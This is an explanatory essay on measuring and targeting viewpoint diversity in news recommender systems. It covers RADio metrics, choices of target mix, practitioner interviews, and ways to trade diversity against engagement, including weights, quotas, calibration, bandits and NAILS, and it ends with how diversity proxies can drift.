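The original versions of the five scores are hard to compare because Calibration has no upper limit, Fragmentation has a maximum of 1, and Alternative Voices is a ratio. Only Fragmentation accounts for the order of the list, though readers are much more likely to notice the first item than the tenth. In 2022, Vrijenhoek, Gabriel Bénédict and colleagues rebuilt all five as *RADio*, a framework of rank-aware divergence metrics. An extended version is a chapter of Vrijenhoek's thesis.

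A RADio user chooses a feature to measure, such as topic or viewpoint, a *target distribution* (the reference mix to compare the list with), and whether the list should be close to that mix or far from it. The reference mix comes from the reader's history for Calibration, from another reader's list for Fragmentation, and from the supply of available items for the remaining three metrics.

The calculation begins by weighting each item by its position. The first item counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. If $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, the share of a category $x$ in the list is

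$$Q^*(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in x} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The second step compares the list's shares $Q$ with the target's shares $P$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 bit and is the same whichever mix comes first. RADio reports the square root, which also lies between 0 and 1.

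The divergence of a list depends on the target it is compared with. Ignoring rank, suppose a list has eight articles from viewpoint A and two from viewpoint B. If the target is equal shares, the average of 80/20 and 50/50 is 65/35. The first half of the formula gives 0.034 and the second 0.039, so the divergence is about 0.073 bits, and RADio would report its square root, 0.27. If the target is 80/20, the divergence is zero. Readers therefore learn very little from a newsroom's report of "low divergence" unless it also states the target.

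Rank weights can change the result just as much. If the two articles from viewpoint B come last, their combined share falls from 20% to 7%, and the distance from an equal target rises to 0.42. If they come first, their share is 51% and the distance drops to 0.01. Putting a minority view at the top can therefore compensate for giving it few articles, which is debatable because it depends on the assumption that attention falls with rank exactly as the weights do.

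RADio puts every metric on one scale by expressing it as a divergence, which has no direction. The original Activation score was positive if the recommendations were more emotional than the supply and negative if they were calmer. RADio's version is positive in both cases, so a critical newsroom aiming for high Activation could get it from unusually bland articles. The 2020 paper had a better solution for Representation, which was to invert the target itself and then aim for a low divergence. A newsroom using RADio would be wise to specify the mix it wants wherever it can, rather than aim for a high divergence from a mix it doesn't want.

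### How much do the scores depend on the design?

Vrijenhoek tried RADio on a public Microsoft dataset of clicks by a million users of MSN News in October and November 2019. She compared the four modern recommenders with two crude ones, which picked articles by popularity or at random.

The modern systems barely differed from each other. On topic Calibration, for instance, they scored between 0.57 and 0.58, against 0.65 for popularity and 0.66 for random choice, so they matched readers' histories somewhat better. Random choice diverged most on every measure. On Representation it scored 0.26, while the others scored between 0.12 and 0.14. A site that looked for high divergence to fill a section of neglected perspectives would therefore have to choose the random system. Vrijenhoek rightly dismisses that conclusion. It's also odd that random picks diverged most from the supply they came from.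 Chance may explain part of this, since departures from the target in opposite directions both add to the score instead of cancelling out.

Some of the labels were also very rough. For Alternative Voices, the software counted a person as a minority voice if it couldn't match them to a Wikipedia page, so the scores reflect fame more than marginalisation. It would count a famous activist from an ethnic minority as a majority voice and an obscure local official from the majority as a minority voice.

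A sensitivity analysis then varied the design of the measures. Replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with Kullback–Leibler divergence produced scores with no upper limit, many of them clustered at the low end. Vrijenhoek states that both versions rank the algorithms in the same order. Her tables mostly support this, but on Representation the popularity system moves from third lowest to lowest. The gaps are small, and the second set of scores comes from a sample of 35,000 users, so the change in rank may be noise.

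Removing the rank weights made it harder to tell systems apart. One of the modern recommenders appeared about as fragmented as the popularity system without the weights, but clearly more fragmented with them. With the weights, scores stabilized after about ten items. Without weights or a cut-off, the three measures that compare a list with the supply fell to zero for every system, because each user's full ranking contained every candidate article and only the order differed.

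The most worrying result is that the topic Calibration score depends on how finely topics are labelled. When Vrijenhoek replaced broad categories such as "sports" with finer ones such as "football_nfl", the average divergence rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8, although the recommendations were identical. A publisher could therefore cut its reported divergence by about a quarter by using coarser labels. Combining each reader's lists over time, instead of scoring them one by one, lowered the divergence by 0.06 for the modern systems and by 0.03 for random choice. Perhaps half of the modern systems' improvement therefore comes from having longer lists, which are more likely to include the smaller categories.

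RADio scores are useful for comparing two systems on the same site with the same labels. Scores from different publishers can't be compared unless the publishers made all these choices in the same way.

### Equal shares, shares of supply or votes?

The target matters even more than these technical choices. Three candidates come up repeatedly for political viewpoints, and each has a serious weakness.

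*Shares of supply* are the easiest to calculate. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) chose them in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, arguing that a uniform target "would impose a normative stance" that might not be realistic or desirable everywhere. But using supply as the target also imposes a stance, because it means treating whatever mix the newsroom publishes as the right one. If a newspaper runs four articles from one side for every article from the other, its recommender can match the supply exactly and still pass on the imbalance. Vrijenhoek acknowledges that RADio can't detect a skewed target, and suggests using outside references such as other publishers' output or official statistics.

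*Electoral shares* are one such reference. They come from outside the newsroom and are public. The usual suggestion is to use parties' shares in government, but if that meant only the governing coalition, the opposition would get no share, so shares of votes or seats in parliament are safer. Even these go out of date between elections. They also don't measure opinion on questions that divide people within parties, such as assisted dying, or the views of groups too small to win a seat.

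*Equal shares* protect smaller positions, but the result depends on the choice of categories. With three categories for left, centre and right, each gets a third. If an editor splits the right into conservatives and nationalists, the right as a whole gets half and the left drops to a quarter. RADio can't correct for this because it treats all categories as unrelated, so it counts two similar left-wing parties as being as far apart as the far left and the far right.

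Equal shares can also be criticized for *false balance*, which means making a settled question look open by giving equal room to a position with little evidence. A feed that paired every article on vaccine safety with one claiming that vaccines cause autism would meet an equal-shares target and mislead its readers. Defenders can reply that equal shares are meant for disputes over values and policy, such as whether to make a vaccine compulsory, and that editors should remove false claims before anyone counts viewpoints. This approach works for the vaccine example but less well for disputes that mix facts and values, such as immigration. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which positions are legitimate.

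False balance can also occur with targets other than equal shares. If a large party repeats a false claim, an electoral target reserves space for the claim, and a supply target does the same if the newsroom has printed it often. All three targets need an independent check on accuracy because a popular claim can be false.

The critical model's *inverse* target needs such a check most. Inverting an 80/20 split gives 20/80, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't specify how to invert a split among more than two opinions. Taking reciprocals would give three views with support of 90%, 9% and 1% about 1%, 10% and 89% of the feed, respectively.

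A newsroom must also decide whether each reader's recommendations have to meet the target or only the combined total. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that no single list needs to cover the full spectrum, as long as the total is complete and unbiased. But if half the readers get only articles from the left and half get only articles from the right, the total matches an equal target exactly, even though the average distance is 0.56 when each reader is scored separately. The combined score would not show the separation that many people want diversity to prevent. A publisher concerned about this should score each reader over a week or a month.

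### Do practitioners mean the same thing by diversity?

Between December 2022 and March 2023, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed 12 people for *Diversity of What?* (2024). The interviewees worked at three Dutch public media organisations that were building or considering a recommender. Six worked for a broadcaster, four for a library and two for a news organisation. The researchers also asked each person to choose a diverse set of five from 15 items of the kind in their organisation's catalogue, while thinking aloud.

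Nearly everyone varied the topic or genre, but their ideas of diversity otherwise differed. Some wanted the five items to differ from each other, while others wanted each item to contain several perspectives, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. Some wanted people to find characters and authors like themselves, and others wanted to show them unfamiliar lives. One person at the broadcaster would have represented parties in proportion to their share in government. Someone at the library wanted to correct for a catalogue dominated by white American men.

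A member of the broadcaster's staff said that some colleagues understood diversity as giving different users different programmes, while others understood it as showing several perspectives on one topic, and that people tended to confuse the two. In RADio's terms, the first would raise Fragmentation and the second would affect Representation.

The news organisation had no diversity term in its recommender. It saw diversity as part of making the news, from choosing stories to choosing reporters, and its editors could switch the recommender off at any time. It also wanted less variety in quality, so it would recommend only items that met its standard. Vrijenhoek and colleagues generalise from cases like this and suggest holding one aspect steady while varying another, such as fixing the topic and varying the viewpoint. This fits the reply to false balance well, because a newsroom can require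 accuracy and seek variety only among the accurate articles.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each view is. Nine of the participants were men and 11 were white, and the choice of items probably influenced what they thought of. But the sample is enough to show that there is no shared definition, even among public organisations in one country with similar missions. The researchers conclude that a standard definition is unlikely and that each organisation should state its own. That seems right, although separate definitions make it harder for outsiders to compare organisations and easier for an organisation to choose a definition it already meets.

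### Media frames and public value

Counting parties or topics misses differences in how journalists tell a story. An article on immigration may focus on jobs, crime or fairness, and a reader who sees only one of these angles gets a narrow picture even if the sources vary. Dattawad and colleagues tried to diversify these angles, which media scholars call *frames*. They used a standard set of 15, including "economic", "morality" and "crime and punishment", and trained software to pick each article's main frame. Their recommender adds a weighted frame term to its prediction of what the reader will click. A positive weight favours frames the reader already knows, and a negative weight favours unfamiliar ones.

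They tested it on click records from Brazilian and Danish news sites. In the Brazilian data, the strongest negative weight raised the divergence between the frames in readers' recommendations and those in their histories from 0.69 to 0.78. It also made the system worse at predicting clicks. The chance that the system ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one fell from 78% without the frame term to 67% with it.

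The Danish results were weaker and harder to interpret. Readers there had already seen nearly 12 of the 15 frames on average, compared with about four in Brazil, so there was little room for novelty. The divergence rose from 0.63 to 0.65 under the strongest push towards unfamiliar frames, but it rose to 0.66 under the strongest push towards *familiar* ones, probably because the lists became more one-sided than the readers' own histories. The problem of direction recurs here, since the score may rise whether a feed is broader or narrower than the reader's history.

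The frame labels were also unreliable, with 67% accuracy on the American test articles and 53% on Portuguese ones. The software was especially weak at recognising "morality", "fairness and equality" and "quality of life", yet it assigned the first two to about half of the Danish articles and the third to more than a quarter of the Brazilian ones. Measuring frames is promising, but these tests are better evidence that a recommender can vary the labels than that readers would see more angles on the news.

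Another approach is to ask people directly what is valuable, instead of deriving it from a theory of democracy. The clearest examples are in the Netherlands and Sweden, though Germany's ARD and ZDF also measure public values of their own. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, describe how NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, uses an app to poll thousands of people a day about programmes they have watched. It turns the answers into a public value score, which it uses as a weight in its recommender. Swedish Radio instead has its journalists label stories that meet public service goals.

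NPO's method is biased because it collects opinions of a programme only from people who chose to watch it. Meese and Herbertson propose to survey a representative sample of Australians, who would rate articles for personal interest and for public interest, whether or not they would have read them. The articles would come from a month's output of the commercial site News.com.au. Software would group them by features such as the fame of the people named in the headline, the headline's emotional tone, and how much it resembles clickbait. Respondents would rate a sample from each group, and a model would use these ratings, which Meese and Herbertson call "civic ground truth", to predict scores for other articles.

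The researchers had not yet run the survey when they published the proposal, so there are no results to judge it by. Asking the public takes some, but not all, of the decision away from editors and engineers. Respondents first read a description of the public interest, partly based on Australian legislation, and the researchers still have to decide how to combine the answers of people who disagree. They plan to produce several scores for people with different civic outlooks, so that the majority's view doesn't override everyone else's.

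Extending the ratings to articles that nobody has rated is more doubtful. The fame measure relies on Wikipedia page views, which Meese and Herbertson acknowledge favour celebrities and popular culture. Headlines about a minister's secret payments and the same minister's secret wedding could score alike for fame, tone and surprise, and a model that uses only those features could not assign them different public value.

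## How is a diversity target combined with predicted engagement?

Before a ranking program can use a diversity measure, the service has to decide how much predicted engagement to give up for a given gain in diversity, and write that decision as a formula. Engineers can add diversity to each item's score, reserve places for items that increase diversity, or reorder the finished list. These methods respond differently when the engagement predictions change.

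### A weight or a quota?

The simplest method adds a diversity term to the value function:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = p(u,i) + w\,d(u,i)$$

Here $p(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will engage with item $i$, and $d(u,i)$ is a diversity score from 0 to 1, such as how unfamiliar the item's viewpoint is to that user. The weight $w$ sets how much predicted engagement the publisher will give up for more diversity. If $w$ is 0.25, the publisher will accept a click probability up to 2.5 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of diversity.

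Suppose item A is a familiar kind of article and item B is a less familiar one. B ranks first under the old engagement model. Engineers then replace that model with a sharper one, which predicts a higher chance that the reader will click A and a lower chance for B.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity score, $d$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Old prediction, $p$ | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Old score, $p + 0.25d$ | 0.625 | 0.650 |
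| New prediction, $p$ | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| New score, $p + 0.25d$ | 0.775 | 0.600 |

A now wins easily although nobody changed the diversity term or its weight, which is an example of displacement. B leads by 0.5 in diversity but now trails by 0.30 in predicted engagement, so that weight would have to exceed 0.6 for B to rank first again.

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning* (Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, says that companies frequently refresh their prediction models but often treat the weights as long-lived constants. Weights that suited an earlier model may not suit its replacement.

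A more accurate engagement model may deserve more influence if the only aim is to find what the reader values. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) proves this for a simple case in which a system ranks two items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours and producers don't try to game it. The best weight on a behaviour is proportional to how faithfully it reflects the user's considered preference, divided by the variance of the prediction. If two behaviours are equally faithful and engineers halve the variance of one prediction, its weight should double relative to the other. But this doesn't justify displacing a diversity term that exists to give smaller parties a hearing, because predicting clicks more accurately doesn't change how much of a hearing they should get.

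A *quota*, or hard constraint, fixes the result instead of the price. The system picks the list $I$ of $N$ items with the highest total predicted engagement, on condition that at least $m$ of them come from a set $D$ of items that count as diverse:

$$\max_{|I|=N} \sum_{i \in I} p(u,i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I \cap D| \ge m$$

The system can take the $m$ most engaging items from $D$ and then fill the other places with the most engaging of the remaining items. If the quota reserved one place and B was the best item in $D$, B would have kept its place under the new model. A weight just above 0.2 was enough to put B ahead of A before the update, but afterwards it takes more than 0.6, so the quota now has the same effect as a weight three times as large.

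Google has used quotas of this kind for new videos. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues reserved slots for new and little-seen items on a short-video platform with billions of users. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a similar test with a dedicated slot. People watched more new material and creators uploaded more, but short-term engagement fell slightly.

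Quotas reduce relevance when good items are scarce. If two of ten places must go to a minority viewpoint, and today's only such articles have a 2% chance of a click, they may displace articles with a 10% chance. A modest weight would not have ranked them that high. Quotas are also rigid. Unless engineers write exceptions, the same number applies to a reader who would welcome more of these articles and to one who has just read five. Finally, a quota does nothing to promote further articles once it is met. If the list already has two such articles, a third with a 9.9% chance of a click ranks below an ordinary article with a 10% chance, whereas even a small weight would put it ahead. A publisher can reduce this last problem by setting a quota as a minimum and applying a weight beyond it, though predicted engagement will usually still determine which eligible items fill the reserved places.

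### Taking account of the rest of the list

Adding diversity to each item's score will also fill the whole list with articles from one unfamiliar party if every article from that party has a high $d$ and the weight is large enough. To avoid this, the system has to choose each item based partly on those already in the list.

*Maximal marginal relevance*, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for search results, builds the list one item at a time. At each step it picks

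$$\arg\max_{i \in R \setminus S} \left[\lambda\,\text{rel}(i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S}\text{sim}(i,j)\right]$$

where $R$ is the set of candidates, $S$ the items already chosen, $\text{rel}(i)$ the relevance of item $i$ and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ its similarity to item $j$. If $\lambda$ is 1, only relevance counts, and if it is 0, only novelty does.

Suppose the system has already chosen the most relevant article. The next most relevant has a relevance of 0.78 but is nearly a copy of the first, with a similarity of 0.9. A third article has a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, the near-copy scores 0.546 − 0.270 = 0.276 and the third article scores 0.420 − 0.030 = 0.390, so the third article comes next. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the near-copy scores higher, 0.612 to 0.530. The diversification step in X's code makes the same kind of tradeoff.

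Carbonell and Goldstein tried their method on five undergraduates, four of whom chose it over ordinary ranking for a search task. The sample is tiny, and people searching for information may want variety more than people scrolling through a feed. The method also has no target mix, so ten differently worded articles from one political side could satisfy it, just as they could satisfy intra-list distance.

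*Calibrated re-ranking* sets a target mix for the recommended list. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) starts with a viewer on a Netflix-style service who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A system with only these proportions to go on would be most accurate if it recommended ten romances, even though about seven romances and three action films would seem natural. Each pick would be right 70% of the time, against 58% if the system picked the two genres in proportion.

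More detailed knowledge doesn't necessarily help. In data from the film-rating site MovieLens, viewers were about 2.1 times as likely to play the top film in a genre as the tenth. This viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film, so they are more likely to play even the tenth romance than the top action film. Accurate predictions alone can therefore lead a recommender to crowd out a minor interest.

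Steck's remedy is to choose the list that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,s(I) - \lambda\,D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_I)$$

where $s(I)$ is the total predicted score of the items, $p$ is the target mix and $q_I$ is the mix in the list. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it grows as the list moves away from the target. Here a higher $\lambda$ gives *less* weight to relevance, the opposite of its role in maximal marginal relevance. Checking every possible list would take too long, so Steck uses a *greedy* procedure, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the film that improves the total most.

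He tested this on about 10 million ratings of four stars or more, treating each as a film the user had played. Recall is the share of plays withheld from the system that appeared in its top ten recommendations.

| $\lambda$ | Recall in the top ten | Divergence from the user's past mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

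The first third of the improvement in calibration reduces recall by almost nothing, while the last small gain removes nearly half of the remaining recall. The engagement a publisher loses by adding diversity therefore depends on how much diversity it already has.

In these tests the target was the user's own history, so a perfectly calibrated list could keep a partisan reader in a partisan feed. Steck recognises this and suggests mixing the history with a broader distribution $p_0$:

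$$\bar p = \beta\,p_0 + (1-\beta)\,p$$

For a reader whose history is 90% left and 10% right, an even split for $p_0$ and a $\beta$ of 0.5 give a new target of 70% left and 30% right. But Steck left $p_0$ out of his experiments, so the table shows the loss from reflecting people's existing interests more evenly, which is probably smaller than the loss from broadening them.

### Exploring with a bandit

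These methods rely on predictions, which are poor for items that few people have seen. A *bandit* is a program that usually picks the option that looks best but sometimes tries others to learn about them. The name comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts.

Su and colleagues used a version called Thompson sampling. The system draws a random score for each video from a bell curve centered on its predicted score, then ranks the videos by these draws. The curve is wider when the prediction is less certain. Suppose a familiar video has a predicted score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new one has 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The new video will rank above the familiar one about one time in six. As people respond to the new video, its curve narrows, and its ranking depends more on their responses and less on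 chance. In a six-week test, this method increased the number of topics to which users responded positively by 1.25%.

Exploration doesn't need much traffic. *Online Matching* (2023), also from Google, describes a system that explored on at most 2% of traffic and applied what it learned to the rest. This raised the number of daily active users by 0.04% over several weeks. But exploration is a poor substitute for a viewpoint target, because it favours items the system is uncertain about. Those items could all share the same viewpoint, and the system favours them less as it learns about them.

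*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify uses a bandit to choose the target mix. When someone opens the app, the bandit picks a mix of music and podcasts suited to the person, the time of day and the device. The system then uses Steck's formula to build a home page close to that mix, and counts a success if the user streams anything from the page. In 1.5% of cases, the bandit tries another mix. It did better when these other mixes were close to the user's past habits than when they were completely random.

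With the bandit, people streamed the podcasts they were shown at a 36.6% higher rate, and total listening time was 1.28% higher, than with a target based on the user's previous 90 days. Spotify adopted it in March 2025. The formula still has a calibration term, but engagement now determines the target mix. If podcasts stopped attracting streams, the bandit would learn to show fewer of them. This is fine for Spotify, which wanted to follow listeners' changing tastes, but a public broadcaster that used the same reward to set its mix of viewpoints would be ranking for engagement again.

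### Can a service gain on both aims?

Increasing diversity doesn't always reduce engagement. A list is *Pareto-optimal* if no other possible list is at least as good on both diversity and engagement and better on one of them. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of scores that such lists achieve, as *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) defines it for relevance and fairness.

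Suppose a news site gets 100 clicks a minute with a diversity score of 0.30. Its engineers find three other settings, which would give 100 clicks and 0.40, 104 clicks and 0.35, or 107 clicks and 0.30. The current system is off the frontier because the second setting would improve both figures. Once the site is on the frontier, it can raise one figure only by lowering the other.

A greedy procedure is one of several reasons a real system can be off the frontier. Steck argued that his greedy procedure would always achieve at least about 63% of the best possible value on a closely related objective. But *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) shows that with some rank weights the greedy list can have a negative value while the best list has a positive one, so no such guarantee holds in general. *ExCalibR* (2023), from Netflix, found much better trade-offs between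 calibration and relevance by solving the problem exactly.

A recommender can also fall short of the frontier because it uses the same weights for everyone. Zhou and colleagues tested a system at Pinterest that chooses from 49 pairs of weights each time a user requests a feed, with one weight for saving a pin and the other for viewing related pins. A setting called $\alpha$ controls how much the system favours one aim over the other. In a two-week test, one value of $\alpha$ raised saves by 0.66% and related-pin views by 0.30%, while another raised saves by 2.26% but cut related-pin views by 0.21%. When they then gave everyone the average of the personalised weights, saves *fell* by 0.24%, so the gains came from varying the weights between requests. Both aims are forms of activity on Pinterest, so this isn't direct evidence about diversity. But a mature commercial system could still gain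 on two aims at once, so a publisher's own system may not be on the frontier either.

Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose only three lists are possible, with engagement and diversity scores of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. All three are on the frontier. But whatever weights the publisher chooses, one of the extreme lists will have a weighted average of at least 5, so the compromise, which always averages 4, is never selected. A quota would select it if the publisher required a diversity score of at least 4 and then chose the most engaging list that qualified.

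### NAILS: a mix for the whole service

A publisher may want a particular mix across all its readers without forcing it on each of them. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues propose a method for this, called NAILS. It multiplies the predicted probability of each article by a ratio:

$$\tilde p(i \mid u) \propto \frac{\tilde p(c_i)}{p(c_i)}\;p(i \mid u)$$

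Here $c_i$ is the article's category, $p(c_i)$ is the share of probability that the existing model gives to that category across all users, and $\tilde p(c_i)$ is the share the publisher wants. If politics has 10% and the publisher wants 20%, the probability of every political article is multiplied by 2. If entertainment has 40% and the publisher wants 20%, the multiplier is 0.5. For a reader with a 6% chance of choosing a certain entertainment story and a 2% chance of choosing a political one, the adjusted values are 3 and 4, so the political story ranks higher. For a reader with chances of 10% and 1%, the values are 5 and 2, so the entertainment story still ranks higher. Another parameter, $\lambda$, controls how the adjusted probabilities are blended with the original ones.

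The method needs no retraining and offers some protection against displacement. If a new engagement model cut politics' share from 10% to 5%, the multiplier would rise from 2 to 4, provided the publisher estimated the shares again, whereas a fixed weight of 0.25 would stay the same.

Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, which cover more than a million users and 125,000 articles. They used two targets, a uniform mix of categories and an "editorial" mix based on the articles available for recommendation. They compared NAILS with CaliRec, Steck's greedy method, using the same targets. The table gives the average divergence between a reader's top ten articles and the target, with each method at its best setting.

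| Target | No adjustment | NAILS | CaliRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | 3.802 | 3.422 | 0.496 |
| Uniform | 4.872 | 3.160 | 0.028 |

By this measure, NAILS barely helps with the editorial target. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because NAILS is designed to produce a mix across the whole readership, while individual lists can differ. Across all the lists combined, NAILS came closer than CaliRec to the editorial mix, though not to the uniform one. Pushing more strongly toward the uniform target, by raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.99, increased the average divergence from 3.160 to 4.034, perhaps because large multipliers filled some lists with rare categories.

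Another version of NAILS picks articles at random according to their adjusted probabilities. It came much closer to the editorial target, with a divergence of 2.025. Nearly all of that improvement came from the randomness, since random picking without any adjustment scored 2.060.

The editorial target slightly improved the prediction of clicks, while the uniform target generally made it worse. The improvement suggests the original model was off the frontier, but it was measured on old records, in which readers could click only on what the site had shown them. The editorial target is based on shares of supply, so it would pass on any imbalance in what the newspaper publishes. Kruse and colleagues leave live tests to future work, so nobody yet knows how readers would respond to the adjusted lists, or whether journalists would start choosing categories because of their multipliers.

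### Who sets the weights?

At most companies, employees choose the weights by hand. They rely on experiments, user surveys and their own judgement, according to Milli, Pierson and Garg. Zhou and colleagues say that this often takes weeks or months, and that decision makers can't clearly see which trade-offs are possible. Pinterest's system makes the choice more explicit. It estimates the results of 25 values of $\alpha$ from past data and lets managers switch between them without retraining. But managers can choose only among the aims that engineers have built in, which here were saves and related-pin views.

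The weight on diversity will tend to disappear, whoever sets it, if the company still judges launches by a week or two of engagement data. Suppose an engineer tests a version with the weight cut by a fifth, clicks rise slightly, and the change ships. After five such launches the weight has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.08, though nobody proposed abandoning diversity. The diversity term can also lose influence while its weight stays at 0.25, because each sharper engagement model that passes the test can have the same effect as the new model had on item B.

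Short tests can also miss the benefits of variety. Su and colleagues report that ordinary experiments on exploration often find neutral or negative effects on engagement. One reason is that both groups of users choose from the same stock of videos, so new hits discovered by one group become available to the other. When the researchers split both the users and the videos between the groups, reserving slots for new videos more than doubled the number that drew over 100 positive responses in a week after their extra exposure ended.

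A publisher can protect a diversity target by making it part of the launch decision. For example, it could block any change that lowers measured diversity below a set floor, or require engineers to retune the diversity weight whenever they update the engagement model. These rules need to apply to the engagement teams as well as the diversity team, because they will make most of the launches that move diversity off target.

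## How could a diversity target itself drift?

Launch rules can keep a diversity target in force, but they can't ensure that it still measures diversity. A publisher ranks articles by labels that software has attached to them, not by diversity itself, and each of the four forms of Goodhart's law suggests a way those labels could stop matching what the publisher wants.

### A full quota with little in it

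Suppose one in ten of a newspaper's articles presents in good faith a position that most of the paper's readers reject. A classifier, software that sorts articles into types, flags 90% of these articles and mistakenly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Real opposing view | No real opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 100 | 900 |
| Articles flagged | 90 | 90 |

The classifier is right about nine articles in ten, but only half of the articles it flags are genuine. If the newspaper reserves three places in each reader's feed for flagged articles and picks among them at random, an average of 1.5 of those places will go to genuine ones. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting by a proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental form because it affects every inexact measure.

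Now suppose that engagement ranking fills the three reserved places and picks three falsely flagged articles for every genuine one. This could easily happen, because an article that mocks an argument uses many of the same words as one that makes it, and partisan readers may enjoy the mockery more. Genuine articles then fill only a quarter of the reserved places, an average of 0.75 per feed, while the metric is still three.

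The shortfall from 3 to 1.5 existed before anyone ranked by the flag, so it is mis-specification. The further fall to 0.75 is proxy drift. A more accurate engagement model can override a fixed weight but not a quota. It could still make this drift worse, because it would be better at finding the falsely flagged articles that readers like.

Reducing false flags would help more than improving detection. If the classifier caught every genuine article, the average would rise only from 0.75 to 0.81. Cutting false flags from 10% to 5% of ordinary articles would raise it to 1.2.

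The newspaper would also need to sample from the flagged articles that the feed actually showed. If staff read a random sample of everything the classifier flagged, they would find that half were genuine and might conclude that nothing had changed. A hundred of the articles shown would be enough to tell whether a quarter or half were genuine, since the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

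### Lists that score well and inform nobody

Extremal drift could occur even with perfect labels. Suppose each article has a political position between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and a recommender maximises the average distance between the articles in a list. Ten articles spaced evenly along the scale score 0.81. Five articles at each end score 1.11, the highest possible score, although the reader sees nothing in between. Among ordinary lists, a higher score usually means a wider range of positions, so the measure looks sound until a system maximises it.

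Another formula would avoid this problem but create a different one. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) sorts articles into five political stances, from −2 to 2, and measures how evenly a user's recommendations are spread across them:

$$\text{Diversity} = -\frac{\sum_{l=-2}^{2} p_l \log p_l}{\log 5}$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of recommendations with stance $l$. Equal shares of all five stances score 1. An even split between the two extremes scores 0.43, and so does an even split between the two left-wing stances, because this formula, like RADio, treats all categories as unrelated. Neither formula measures whether the articles are accurate or well argued, so a recommender could fill every category with the worst article in it and keep its score.

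### Do people notice the diversity?

A list that scores as diverse may not seem diverse to the people who see it. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, tested this in four studies with more than 500 participants in total. They showed people lists of seven films or recipes that differed in *intra-list similarity*, the opposite of intra-list distance, and asked how diverse each list was. They calculated similarity either from numerical representations that software had learned or from descriptive features (genre for films; ingredients and cooking directions for recipes).

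| Basis of the metric | Tracked perceptions of films? | Tracked perceptions of recipes? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned representations | Yes | No |
| Descriptive features | No | Yes |

Each method therefore worked for one kind of item and failed for the other. Even in the successful film study, the correlation between computed similarity and perceived diversity was only −0.39. People gave the most uniform of the three main lists an average diversity rating of 3.17, the middle one 4.12 and the most varied one 4.05. They noticed the first increase in variety but not the second, so a recommender that kept raising its diversity score would have made its lists less relevant without making them seem more varied.

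Asking people what matters to them didn't solve the problem either. Participants most often gave genre as their reason for calling films similar, yet the metric based on genre failed. Item order didn't significantly affect their ratings, although Jesse and colleagues note that an earlier study with longer lists found signs of an effect. Measures such as RADio, which give the first item ten times the weight of the tenth, may therefore differ from readers' impressions.

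Diversity is probably harder to measure in news. Jesse and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Starke and others, which found that similarity measures matched people's judgements much less well for news than for films or recipes. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, notes that researchers often don't check their measures against people's judgements.

When a computed diversity score doesn't match readers' perceptions, the perceptions may be at fault. Someone who knows little about politics may find a feed varied without noticing that a major party is missing from it. Perceived diversity is therefore a poor test of whether readers are better informed, though it is a good test of whether they feel better served. The 2026 filter-bubble study allowed for this by having people in its control group rate the diversity of the news they had been shown, then rate it again after they were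 given clearer information about what they had read.

### Do people read what they are shown?

The causal form of Goodhart's law could apply to exposure to diverse viewpoints. People who see many viewpoints may be well informed because they are curious and look for them. If a recommender shows the same articles to someone who isn't curious, that person's exposure increases, but they may not learn more.

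Suppose a reader sees 20 articles a day and opens 10% of those from their own side and 3% of those from the other side. If four of the 20 are from the other side, the reader opens 0.12 of these a day, or about one every eight days. Showing eight instead of four doubles that to 0.24. The policy therefore works, even though articles from the other side make up 40% of what the reader sees and only 17% of what they open. But if the reader learns to scroll past such articles and the 3% falls to 1.5%, the gain in reading disappears while exposure stays twice as high. A publisher can detect this form of drift by tracking how often people open the added articles over several months.

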